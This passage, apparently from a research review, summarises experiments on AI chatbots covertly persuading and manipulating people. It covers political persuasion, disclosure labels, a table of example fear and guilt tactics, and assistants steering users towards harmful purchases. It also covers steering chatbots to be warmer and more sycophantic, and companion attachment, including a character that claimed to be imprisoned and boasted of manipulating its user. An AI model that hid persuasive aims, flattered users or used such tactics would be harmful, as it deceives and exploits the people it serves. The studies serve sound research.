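covert: 0.05 × 25 ≈ 1 point

open: 0.49 × 25 ≈ 12 points

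The covert effect plausibly lies between zero and a little over 2 points. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, covert persuasion changed the share of people who agreed with the chatbot by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. The open conversation changed it by 21 percentage points. There was no sign in the weekly surveys that the covert effect grew over time.

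Timing favours the open conversation in this comparison, because participants rated their views immediately after it but might have read the covert chatbot's last remark weeks before the survey. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. If the open conversation's effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the Levers experiments, about 40% of it would remain after a month. That would be 0.14 SD, or 5 points, which is still about four times the covert effect.

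### Why the covert chatbot changed so little

The models did persuade people in a separate experiment, where one open conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

Secrecy does not seem to have been the main problem either. Before the basic-income experiment began, the researchers had paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had hidden instructions to argue to some of them that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. By the end of the study, nine weeks after the chatbot had returned to normal, there was no clear effect. This test was less formal than the main one because the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, but it suggests that a chatbot can covertly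 persuade people when they are discussing the topic with it.

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested financial topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned.

Those people lower the average effect, but not enough to explain why it was so small. Being in the covert group raised the chance of seeing at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If all of the effect came from people who saw such an argument, their opinions moved by 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 SD. That is a little over 2 points out of 100, compared with 12 for the open conversation.

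The covert chatbot's arguments also had little substance. In a typical conversation where it raised basic income, the sentences that named the policy totaled 54 words, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. The version that argued against basic income often began by acknowledging its benefits. If persuasion depends on giving people a lot of relevant information, one or two sentences should have little effect.

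Low attention may also have contributed, since someone who wants help with a budget has little reason to dwell on a passing remark about government policy. The experiment did not measure attention, so its role is harder to assess than that of the shortage of openings. Participants whose earlier conversations suggested many natural openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few, but their opinions did not change more.

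The remarks may have had an effect that soon faded. The covert chatbot's effect was 0.10 SD among people who had talked about a suitable subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, about three times the overall figure, and 0.06 SD among those who had done so in the previous week. This is weak evidence, because the researchers defined these groups after the experiment and people who discuss money shortly before a survey may differ from others.

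### What the field experiment leaves open

A company could instruct its chatbot to argue more often and at more length, but people would be more likely to notice. Even the restrained version made participants slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also a little less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend, although they sent about as many messages as other participants and trusted it as much.

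The experiment provides little evidence about companion chatbots. Four weeks of trip planning can make a chatbot familiar, but the researchers did not try to create affection or dependence. People who confide in a companion every evening give it far more chances to persuade them, and may care about the views it expresses. The effect was somewhat larger among participants who had trusted the platform most at the start (0.06 SD, compared with 0.02 SD for the rest), but the difference could be due to chance, and trusting a chatbot's answers is different from being attached to it.

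Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues where people have firmer opinions, such as abortion. The result may not apply outside politics. Someone who asks which washing machine to buy has already raised the subject and wants a recommendation, so a biased chatbot would not have to wait for a chance to bring it up. The same is true when a voter asks whom to support. Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, which Velez and colleagues cite, found that only about one in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation, but those conversations may resemble the open conversation more than the covert one.

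Small effects can also matter when a chatbot reaches many people. If covert persuasion changes the position of one person in 100, a chatbot with a million users could change the position of 10,000, which could decide a close referendum. But the estimate of one in 100 is uncertain, and the plausible range includes no effect.

Some features of the design, such as paying people to chat and suggesting economic topics to them, probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary life. Others may have made it smaller. Participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, and the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could also train its model to persuade or have it draw on slanted sources.

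### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

The open conversation worked even though many participants could tell it was meant to persuade them. They rated its chatbot far more likely to be trying to persuade them than the chatbot in an unrelated chat. An explicit warning might still make a difference, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested one in July 2026.

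They recruited 1,500 British adults and gave each one of 60 issues on which chatbots had been especially persuasive in the Levers experiments. A chatbot running on GPT-5.6 Terra argued for the policy, using the Levers instruction to rely on information and hide its aim. All participants read that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the researchers varied what people saw before and during the chat:

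- One group saw no label, and their opinions moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position.
- Another group saw a label and a banner saying that they were talking to an AI, and moved 13.1 points.
- A third group saw the AI label and also read that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to conceal this. They could read the position it would argue for and its actual instructions. Their opinions moved 6.3 points.

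Telling participants that the chatbot was an AI had practically no effect on persuasion, probably because nearly everyone already knew. In every group, at least 98% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Harari's proposal to make AI systems identify themselves would therefore have done almost nothing to limit persuasion here.

A label revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions cut the persuasive effect by about half. Participants who saw it thought of more counterarguments, found the conversation more manipulative and felt less warmly towards the chatbot. They also favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. They stayed engaged, writing slightly more messages than people who saw no label. In real life, some people would see the label and never start the conversation. The experiment could not measure this because it required at least two rounds of conversation.

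The notice revealed several things at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered. People may have objected to the attempt to persuade them, or only to the instruction to hide it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, suggest that less information can be enough to reduce persuasion. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a short warning that language models can have instructions to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively, reduced political persuasion by 48%. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the chatbot would argue for made no further difference. The warning did not clearly reduce people's trust in AI in general.

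### Why disclosure mattered less for conspiracy theories

When Costello and colleagues announced the chatbot's aim in their debunking experiment, the effect fell by less than 2 points, though their results are compatible with a reduction of up to 6. In politics, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a reduction of nearly 7 points, with a plausible range from 4 to 9. The true gap between the two reductions could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10 points.

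If there is a real gap, the difference in subject may explain it. Most policy debates have good arguments on both sides, so a person who learns that a chatbot will present only one side has reason to discount what it says, whereas a conspiracy theory often rests on a claim that evidence can refute. If a man thinks the flag on the moon waved in the wind, the rod along its top edge explains what he saw, regardless of why the chatbot mentioned it. Orchinik and Rand likewise caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, than for political attitudes.

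The notices also differed. The one in the conspiracy experiment told participants that the AI would try to change their minds. The political notice added that the chatbot was instructed to hide its aim, and Orchinik and Rand's warning added that the information might be biased. Both additions give people a reason to doubt the evidence, which announcing the aim alone does not.

Conspiracy believers may also have learned little from the announcement, because they had just described their theory and the chatbot immediately disputed it. This explanation is weaker, since the political participants had also read that a campaign was behind the conversation, yet the fuller notice still halved the effect. A direct test would give people the same notice before both kinds of conversation.

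## Tests of manipulation in financial, health and personal decisions

The political experiments measured how much people's opinions changed, whatever methods the chatbot used. A test of manipulation also has to examine the methods, because a chatbot can change someone's mind with good evidence, or use fear and fail to change it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both the chatbot's methods and their effects. They ran nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, using a chatbot based on the company's Gemini 3 Pro model.

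### Propensity and efficacy

Propensity is how often a model tries to manipulate. The researchers measured it as the share of the model's messages that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues. In the invented examples below, a chatbot argues that police should use live facial recognition in public places, one of the policies in the studies.

| Cue | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | "Without these cameras, your child could be next." |
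| Appeal to guilt | "If you oppose this, the next victim is on your conscience." |
| Othering and maligning | "Only criminals and their friends object." |
| Doubt about one's surroundings | "The newspapers will never tell you how well it works." |
| Doubt about one's own perception | "You're probably misremembering how safe your street was." |
| False promise | "Burglary in your town will end within a month." |
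| Pressure to conform | "All your neighbours have already accepted this." |
| False urgency or scarcity | "After today, your opinion won't count." |

Efficacy is how much the chatbot changes people's beliefs or behaviour compared with a control group that reads static cards instead. The cards also favoured one side, so efficacy measures the chatbot's effect beyond that of one-sided written material. It does not distinguish between methods of persuasion, so a change produced by sound arguments counts as much as one produced by threats.

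The other participants exchanged at least five messages with a chatbot that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. Some talked to a version told to use manipulative cues. Others talked to a version that had the same kind of goal but was not told to use these cues, and was instructed not to invent information or deceive anyone.

In the policy studies, participants rated a policy under debate in their country. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they compared two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but often causes grogginess and a slower one with few side effects. Participants could then act on their opinion by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and by giving up part of a small bonus. The researchers invented the funds, the supplements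 and the campaign groups that asked for donations.

### Results by subject and country

The table gives the percentage of participants with each outcome, calculated from the counts in the paper. A belief counted as strengthened if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the end of the scale, and as reversed if it crossed the midpoint to the chatbot's side.

| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with only a goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
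|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy** | | | |
| Belief strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Belief reversed | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Signed a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| **Finance** | | | |
| Belief strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Belief reversed | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Asked for an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Invested the bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| **Health** | | | |
| Belief strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 |
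| Belief reversed | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Asked for an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The chatbots had the largest effect on financial decisions. In health, the chatbot given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. The chatbot told to manipulate did better than the cards only at reversing beliefs. Behaviour changed less than belief. The chatbots clearly increased petition signing and investment of the bonus, but not the other four actions.

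The health and finance results are hard to compare because the cards also differed. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and strengthened beliefs far more often than the finance cards, so the health chatbot had less to add. Participants also found the health chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive, possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. In finance, a conversation may simply have helped people understand the funds.

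Results in India differed clearly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britain and the United States differed from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants were more likely to act on policy and health questions, but their existing beliefs strengthened less often. These comparisons show that results from one country may not apply in another. Because they combine the chatbot groups with the people who read cards, they don't show whether people in India are easier or harder for a chatbot to manipulate.

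### Whether more cues meant more effect

In the policy studies, 30.3% of messages contained a manipulative cue when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only a goal. Yet the two versions changed beliefs and behaviour by nearly the same amount, with no detectable difference between them. Perhaps most of the persuasion came from ordinary arguments, as the results on information density suggest.

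The finance and health results are less clear. Telling the AI to manipulate strengthened more financial beliefs than giving it only the goal. It also strengthened and reversed more health beliefs. But the researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unknown whether cues caused these differences. The version given only the goal was also told not to deceive, which may have reduced its effect.

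Some manipulative cues may backfire. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations that appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those that maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations. A chatbot might, for example, appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

The counts are approximate because a language model made them. It was 95% accurate on clear examples labelled by experts, but only 57% accurate on a harder set when compared with ordinary people's judgements.

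*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) also found a mismatch between a chatbot's tactics and its effect on people. In the study, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States asked a chatbot for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. The researchers scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, but the scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. A company that screens its chatbot's messages for guilt-tripping and false urgency could therefore miss the conversations that influence people most.

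### Choices with a wrong answer

Neither fund in the DeepMind studies was clearly a bad choice, so a participant who switched was not necessarily harmed. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people choices in which one option was best and three were harmful.

Each participant considered three situations. The financial ones involved buying a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or clothes online. The harmful options were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low initial price but costly subscription fees. The emotional situations involved low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend or criticism at work. The best option in these was to deal with the problem constructively, and the harmful ones were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

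Participants rated the four options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again. All the assistants ran on GPT-4o and had information about the participant's personality. The neutral assistant had instructions to serve the user's interests. The manipulative assistant had a hidden scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the person to one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. A third assistant had the same scoring system and a list of manipulation tactics, such as flattery, guilt and claiming that a deal would end today.

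| Change in preferred option | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: towards a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: towards a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful changes in financial decisions, 35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the manipulative one. The table uses the detailed results, which add up to 100%.

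The manipulative assistants clearly made decisions worse, but the percentages for harmful changes exaggerate how many good decisions they spoiled, because they include people who already preferred one harmful option and switched to another. Average ratings show the size of the effect more clearly. In financial decisions, the average rating of the option that the manipulative assistant promoted rose from 5.5 to 7.0 out of 10, while that of the best option fell from 6.4 to 5.8. With the neutral assistant, the best option's average rating rose from 6.2 to 7.2.

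Giving the assistant the list of tactics did not increase harmful choices, which agrees with the DeepMind policy results. The test was weak, though, because each group had only about 40 people and the assistant without the list could also use such tactics.

Most participants called the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial conversations, 13% of those who talked to the manipulative assistant mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 29% of those whose manipulative assistant had the list of tactics. In the emotional conversations, the figures were 8% and 10%. The researchers did not ask directly about hidden motives, so more people may have been suspicious. Still, the financial figures suggest that obvious tactics could make manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective.

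Sabour and colleagues also tested whether any of 27 personal and situational factors made people more vulnerable. In each area, only one was clearly linked to people's decisions. People with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial changes, and people with a stronger sense of obligation to return favours and follow social norms made better emotional decisions. With so many factors tested, these links could be due to chance. Like the research on suggestibility, the study gives no reliable way to identify in advance who will give in.

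### A small study of moral judgement

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change the moral judgements of 53 people in Hong Kong. On a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot for five minutes each. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about a neutral subject instead, such as cats and dogs.

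The chatbot argued for leniency if someone's rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings that it tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, but that result is based on only 26 people. Participants' views on how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently.

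Participants gave both chatbots similar ratings for how likeable and convincing they were. Teng and colleagues conclude that people did not notice the attempt to influence them, but they did not ask participants whether they had noticed it, and someone can like a chatbot and still see that it is taking a side.

The design also makes the effect hard to measure, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. To check for this drift, the researchers looked at high and low ratings of acts that participants had not discussed. These ratings did not change immediately, which is evidence that the conversation had a real effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings of undiscussed acts also fell, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. This narrowed the gap between the two, so the paper's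 claim that the effect grew stronger is doubtful.

Researchers repeating the study should assign the chatbot's direction at random instead of basing it on the first rating. The control group should discuss the same acts with a balanced chatbot, since thinking about an act for five minutes might change a judgement by itself. The original researchers planned their sample to detect large effects, so a replication would also need many more people, preferably not all from one university. Researchers should also ask participants directly whether they noticed any persuasion.

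### Small stakes, instructed models and single conversations

People may follow bad advice more readily when they have little or nothing to lose. The participants in Sabour and colleagues' study were choosing products for an imaginary customer, and those in the DeepMind studies could lose only a small bonus. But Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental illnesses to protect them, and some of those people might have been easier to manipulate. So it is unclear whether the effects would be smaller or larger in real decisions.

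Chatbots can also influence a real choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive after the study. A randomly selected fifth of the books were sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with an ordinary search page and 61.2% of the time with a chatbot told to promote those books. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the chatbot's rate only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. But the stakes were still low, and about two thirds of participants gave up their book when offered a dollar instead.

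Labels may work better if they point out the manipulation itself. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people's beliefs moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards a chatbot's hidden goal in ordinary conversations, but only 3.3 points when on-screen labels showed the chatbot's manipulative tactics as they occurred.

All these experiments gave the chatbot someone to persuade or something to promote, so they measure what a company or fraudster could do with a model rather than how models usually behave. DeepMind also ran simulated conversations in which one model played the user. When the other model was told only to help the user decide, 1.9% of its messages contained a manipulative cue. The rate was 22.3% when it had a hidden goal and 64.5% when it was told to manipulate. Even a low rate is hard to generalise, because *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that models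 have no stable tendency to manipulate across tasks. King (2026) also warns in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in DeepMind's studies may not predict behaviour outside them.

Most of the experiments ended after one session, and only Teng and colleagues measured people's views again weeks later. None of the participants in any of the studies had earlier experience with the chatbot's advice. Someone who uses a manipulative chatbot for months might lose money on its recommendations and stop listening to it. But if the harm is less obvious, they may come to rely on it more, especially if they enjoy its company.

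## How people become attached to a chatbot

In January 2023 a software engineer published an account, under the pseudonym "blaked", of falling in love with a chatbot character within days. He had worked in technology for more than a decade, studied AI safety for several years and knew how language models produce text. He had assumed that Blake Lemoine, the engineer who thought Google's LaMDA was sentient, did not understand the technology.

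At first blaked thought of chatbots as "stupid autocompletes". Then he tried Character.AI, a service where users create characters by describing them. He asked for a character named Charlotte, an artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI that matches people at most tasks) designed to give him the ideal girlfriend experience. He expected crude flattery and planned to laugh at it. Instead they discussed free will and personal identity, and Charlotte answered his sarcasm with sarcasm, which few people he knew could do.

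Charlotte, a chatbot character, replied at any hour and never got tired, so one man talked to it for hours and missed it when he stopped. If a reply made no sense, he generated another until he got a good one, and so helped to write the personality he was falling for. Before long he enjoyed talking to Charlotte more than to 99% of people.

Charlotte, the character, then asked whether it was ethical to keep it imprisoned for his entertainment, and asked again when he avoided the question. He felt guilty and started planning how to preserve Charlotte. The model forgot what he had written half an hour earlier, so he wanted to build one with a better memory and train it on their saved conversations. He also imagined putting Charlotte in charge of a future superhuman AI, hoping the character's fondness for him would stop the AI from destroying the world.

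A new conversation with the same character ended the infatuation. When he asked how it felt, Charlotte cheerfully replied that it had found a potent way to manipulate people. He was shocked and began to question the episode. Charlotte then told him that attachments like his were common and usually ended badly. He stopped talking to the character, but went back at least once after a reader's comment tempted him.

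His technical knowledge did not protect him because he decided that Charlotte was a character running on the program, much as his own personality ran on his brain. After that, facts about the program no longer seemed to him like reasons to doubt the character. Weizenbaum's secretary had likewise watched Weizenbaum build ELIZA and still confided in it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) makes the same point about current chatbots, which can come to matter to people who understand that they are talking to a machine.

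An acquaintance vouched for blaked's identity, but the account is one man's description of his own feelings. He was also depressed after a bad year and had just left a relationship. Among readers who tried similar characters, one reported being overwhelmed by romantic feelings, while another found that the chatbot mostly paraphrased what he typed.

Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA was a person. Google had asked him to check whether it produced hateful language, and his conversations with it moved on to its rights and its supposed fear of being switched off. Lemoine, who was also a priest, said his belief was religious, not scientific. He tried to find LaMDA a lawyer. Google replied that its own reviewers had found no evidence of sentience. According to blaked, the talk of sentience that won Lemoine over would not have worked on him, but the witty replies did. If he is right, people who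 feel immune after reading someone else's conversation with a chatbot may still be won over by a different one.

### Closeness after fifteen minutes

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) compared how easily chatbots and people create closeness, in experiments with 492 students at German universities.

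They used the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. In this version, a participant typed an answer to each question and then read the partner's answer to the same one. After three warm-up questions, some participants answered eight small-talk questions and others answered eight "deep-talk" questions, for example about their most treasured memory or what they valued most in a friendship. Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from barely touching to almost completely overlapping.

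The researchers had prepared all of the partner's answers in advance. Some came from six real students in a laboratory, and the rest came from PaLM 2, a Google language model instructed to invent six students and answer for them. The website added short random pauses so that the exchange seemed live. In the first experiment, all participants thought their partner was human. In the second, which used only the deep-talk questions, the researchers told new participants that their partner was an AI, even when the answers came from a real student.

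| Conversation | What participants believed | Closeness with human answers (1–9) | Closeness with AI answers (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | Partner is human | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Deep talk | Partner is human | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Deep talk | Partner is an AI | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |

The last row is an estimate from the paper's averages. The AI's advantage in deep talk was 0.63 points, or about 0.36 SD, while the gap in small talk could be due to chance.

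A likely reason for the advantage is self-disclosure. The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. The AI could write as an invented student without the risk that a real student takes in telling a stranger something painful. The students in the laboratory had also written their answers believing that someone in the same room would read them.

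However, the comparison is based on the answers of only six students and six invented characters, who may also have differed in other ways. The students had no instructions to win anyone over, and might have done better if they had tried.

The paper's title adds that the AI's advantage exists "only when labelled as human". The advantage nearly disappeared under the AI label, but the difference in advantage between the two labels was small enough that it could be chance. Stronger evidence shows that the AI label reduced closeness across both kinds of answers, from 4.17 to 3.72. Participants who thought they were writing to an AI also wrote shorter answers, perhaps because they saw less point in making an effort.

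Participants who believed their partner was an AI still felt about 1 point closer by the end than after the warm-up questions, compared with 1.2 points for those who believed it was human. Labelling the AI honestly weakened the bond but did not prevent it. A fraudster who uses a language model to court a victim would hide the AI and so avoid even this small reduction in closeness.

### Turning warmth up and down

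Feeling close to someone after fifteen minutes is much weaker than being attached to them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed people for a month and varied how relationship-seeking the chatbot was, meaning how strongly it presented itself as wanting a personal bond. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and gradually reveals more about its supposed self.

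The researchers controlled this behaviour with a method called steering. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers before it produces each word. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and personal and the other formal and distant. From these they calculated another list of numbers, the steering vector, which makes warm replies more likely when added to the model's own numbers at one layer. Subtracting it makes the model colder:

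steered numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ controls how warmly the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaves. The experiments used five values from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), and at 0 the model behaved normally. A written instruction to be friendly or formal would have been simpler, but participants could have undone it by asking the chatbot to behave differently. In tests, such requests barely changed the steered model's behavior.

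Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users or flattered them at the expense of accuracy. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% as λ increased from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than the experiments used. Some of the effects of the warm versions may therefore come from their agreeing with users rather than from their warmth.

In the month-long experiment, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Half discussed personal subjects such as health and relationships, and half debated government policy. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later. The table compares the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0) in the month-long experiment.

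| Measure (0–100) | Average difference, warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is engaging | +7.4 | Difference shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Chatbot is helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) | No clear change in the difference |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm versions |
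| Chatbot is more a friend than a tool | +14.5 | Stable after the first week |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Compared only before and after |

Moderate warmth (λ = 0.5) had the largest effects. People liked the warmest version less, perhaps because its claims of feelings and experiences seemed false or excessive. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.3, already close to the level with the largest effects.

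### Liking less and wanting more

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction that addiction researchers make between liking an experience and wanting to repeat it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may still want to play after the pleasure has gone. In their experiment, the warm versions became less engaging over the month, while participants grew sadder when the week's conversations ended.

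The evidence for growing "wanting" is weaker than the evidence for declining "liking". It depends mainly on one question about sadness, and most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and their pay for good. Those losses could explain the increase, but they applied to warm and cold versions alike, so they can't easily explain the 6-point difference between the two.

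At the end of the study, the researchers announced that they would shut down the servers, and participants could either finish immediately or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye. After a month, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than the others had (66 out of 100, compared with 36). The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as after a single conversation, when the rate works out to about 28%. Some companion apps try to keep people from leaving when they say goodbye.

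But 28% is a high rate for people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so many goodbyes are probably just politeness. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long or the single-conversation study, which makes the comparison less reliable. On average, people did not say goodbye to warm versions more often than to cold ones. The rate was highest for moderately warm versions, but it also rose for the coldest. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% liked it less afterwards, compared with 2–4% for the others.

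Some people may react more strongly than the average. The researchers followed each participant's ratings over time and found that 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated that for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. When they compared warm versions that discussed personal subjects with cold ones that discussed policy, the estimate was one more for every 11 people. A slight rise in wanting and a slight fall in liking were enough to put someone in this group, so it would be wrong to call all 23% dependent.

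Participants felt slightly better right after a conversation with a warm version of the chatbot, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, the warm and cold groups did not differ in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and contact with others). The study was large enough to detect differences of about 0.1 standard deviations.

People who had discussed personal subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who had debated policy. Compared with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, those who had debated policy were slightly better off, and those who had discussed personal subjects were no worse off. The personal conversations may therefore have done people no harm, but only taken up time they could have used better.

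After a month with a warm version, people also rated AI systems in general 11 points higher on seeming conscious and 5 points higher on being conscious. A single conversation had not changed their view of whether AI was conscious. Most still thought it was not. Lemoine's belief was extreme, but the experiment suggests that regular contact with a friendly chatbot makes ordinary people slightly more inclined to believe that AI is conscious.

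### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The steering experiments tested how the chatbot's manner affects people. A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab instead varied whether people typed or spoke, and what they talked about. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice, making nine groups. More than 70% of participants had never used a companion chatbot.

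On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but spent slightly less time with other people. Because every group used the chatbot, either change could have had another cause, such as holidays or the season.

The differences between groups were also small. After adjustment for time spent, voice users scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than text users on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, and 0.07 to 0.11 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5 for emotional dependence, which covers distress at being without the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Text conversations contained more emotional language than spoken ones. So a more humanlike chatbot does not necessarily create a stronger bond, perhaps because people who read a reply can imagine whatever voice suits them.

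Personal subjects were associated with slightly more loneliness but less emotional dependence than free conversation. The steering study's finding that personal subjects increased people's reliance on the chatbot doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Kirk and colleagues compared them with policy debates. Their measure of reliance also included acting on the chatbot's advice, which people can do without needing its company. The MIT participants received a set subject each day, such as what they were most grateful for, which is different from choosing to turn to a chatbot after an argument.

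The most widely reported result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and with less contact with other people. Participants used it for about five minutes a day on average, while the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. The researchers did not assign people to heavy use, so it may not have caused these outcomes. They adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, but an event during the month, such as a partner moving out, could have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to ChatGPT more.

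Other correlations suggest who may be more vulnerable. Participants who trusted the chatbot more, saw it as a friend or had used companion chatbots before tended to be more dependent on it at the end of the study. Older participants and those whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender also tended to be more dependent.

In the same project, OpenAI used software to analyse nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that signs of emotional engagement were rare except among a small group of heavy voice users, who were also more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, and the data do not cover apps that people open specifically for company. Still, the data suggest that averages across all users are a poor guide to the few who are most involved. In the survey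 that preceded the steering study, a third of the British participants said they had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily.

### Relief from loneliness

Companion chatbots can make people less lonely for a while. In experiments that Julian De Freitas and colleagues first published in 2024, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Over a week of daily use, people were less lonely after each conversation. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit. These experiments had control groups, so they provide stronger evidence than the small decline in the MIT trial.

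Users' own reports are similar. In research that *Human 2.0?* reviews, users of the companion app Replika said that it eased their loneliness and was always available, but that it could become addictive. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* reports that people also use companions to vent, cope with stress and practise conversation. In a survey of about 1,000 student users of Replika by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 3% said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey covered only people who had chosen to keep using the app, so it can't show how often Replika fails to help.

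Findings over longer periods are less favourable. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a meta-analysis of 21 papers in which chatbot use and loneliness each predicted more of the other. This is compatible with short-term relief. For example, a widower may feel better after an evening's conversation but still have nobody to visit the next day, so he opens the app again.

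The benefit probably also depends on the person. *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026) surveyed 277 active users of AI companions and found that the intimacy users formed in response to loneliness varied with their age and with how they usually relate to people close to them.

### Whether it is really attachment

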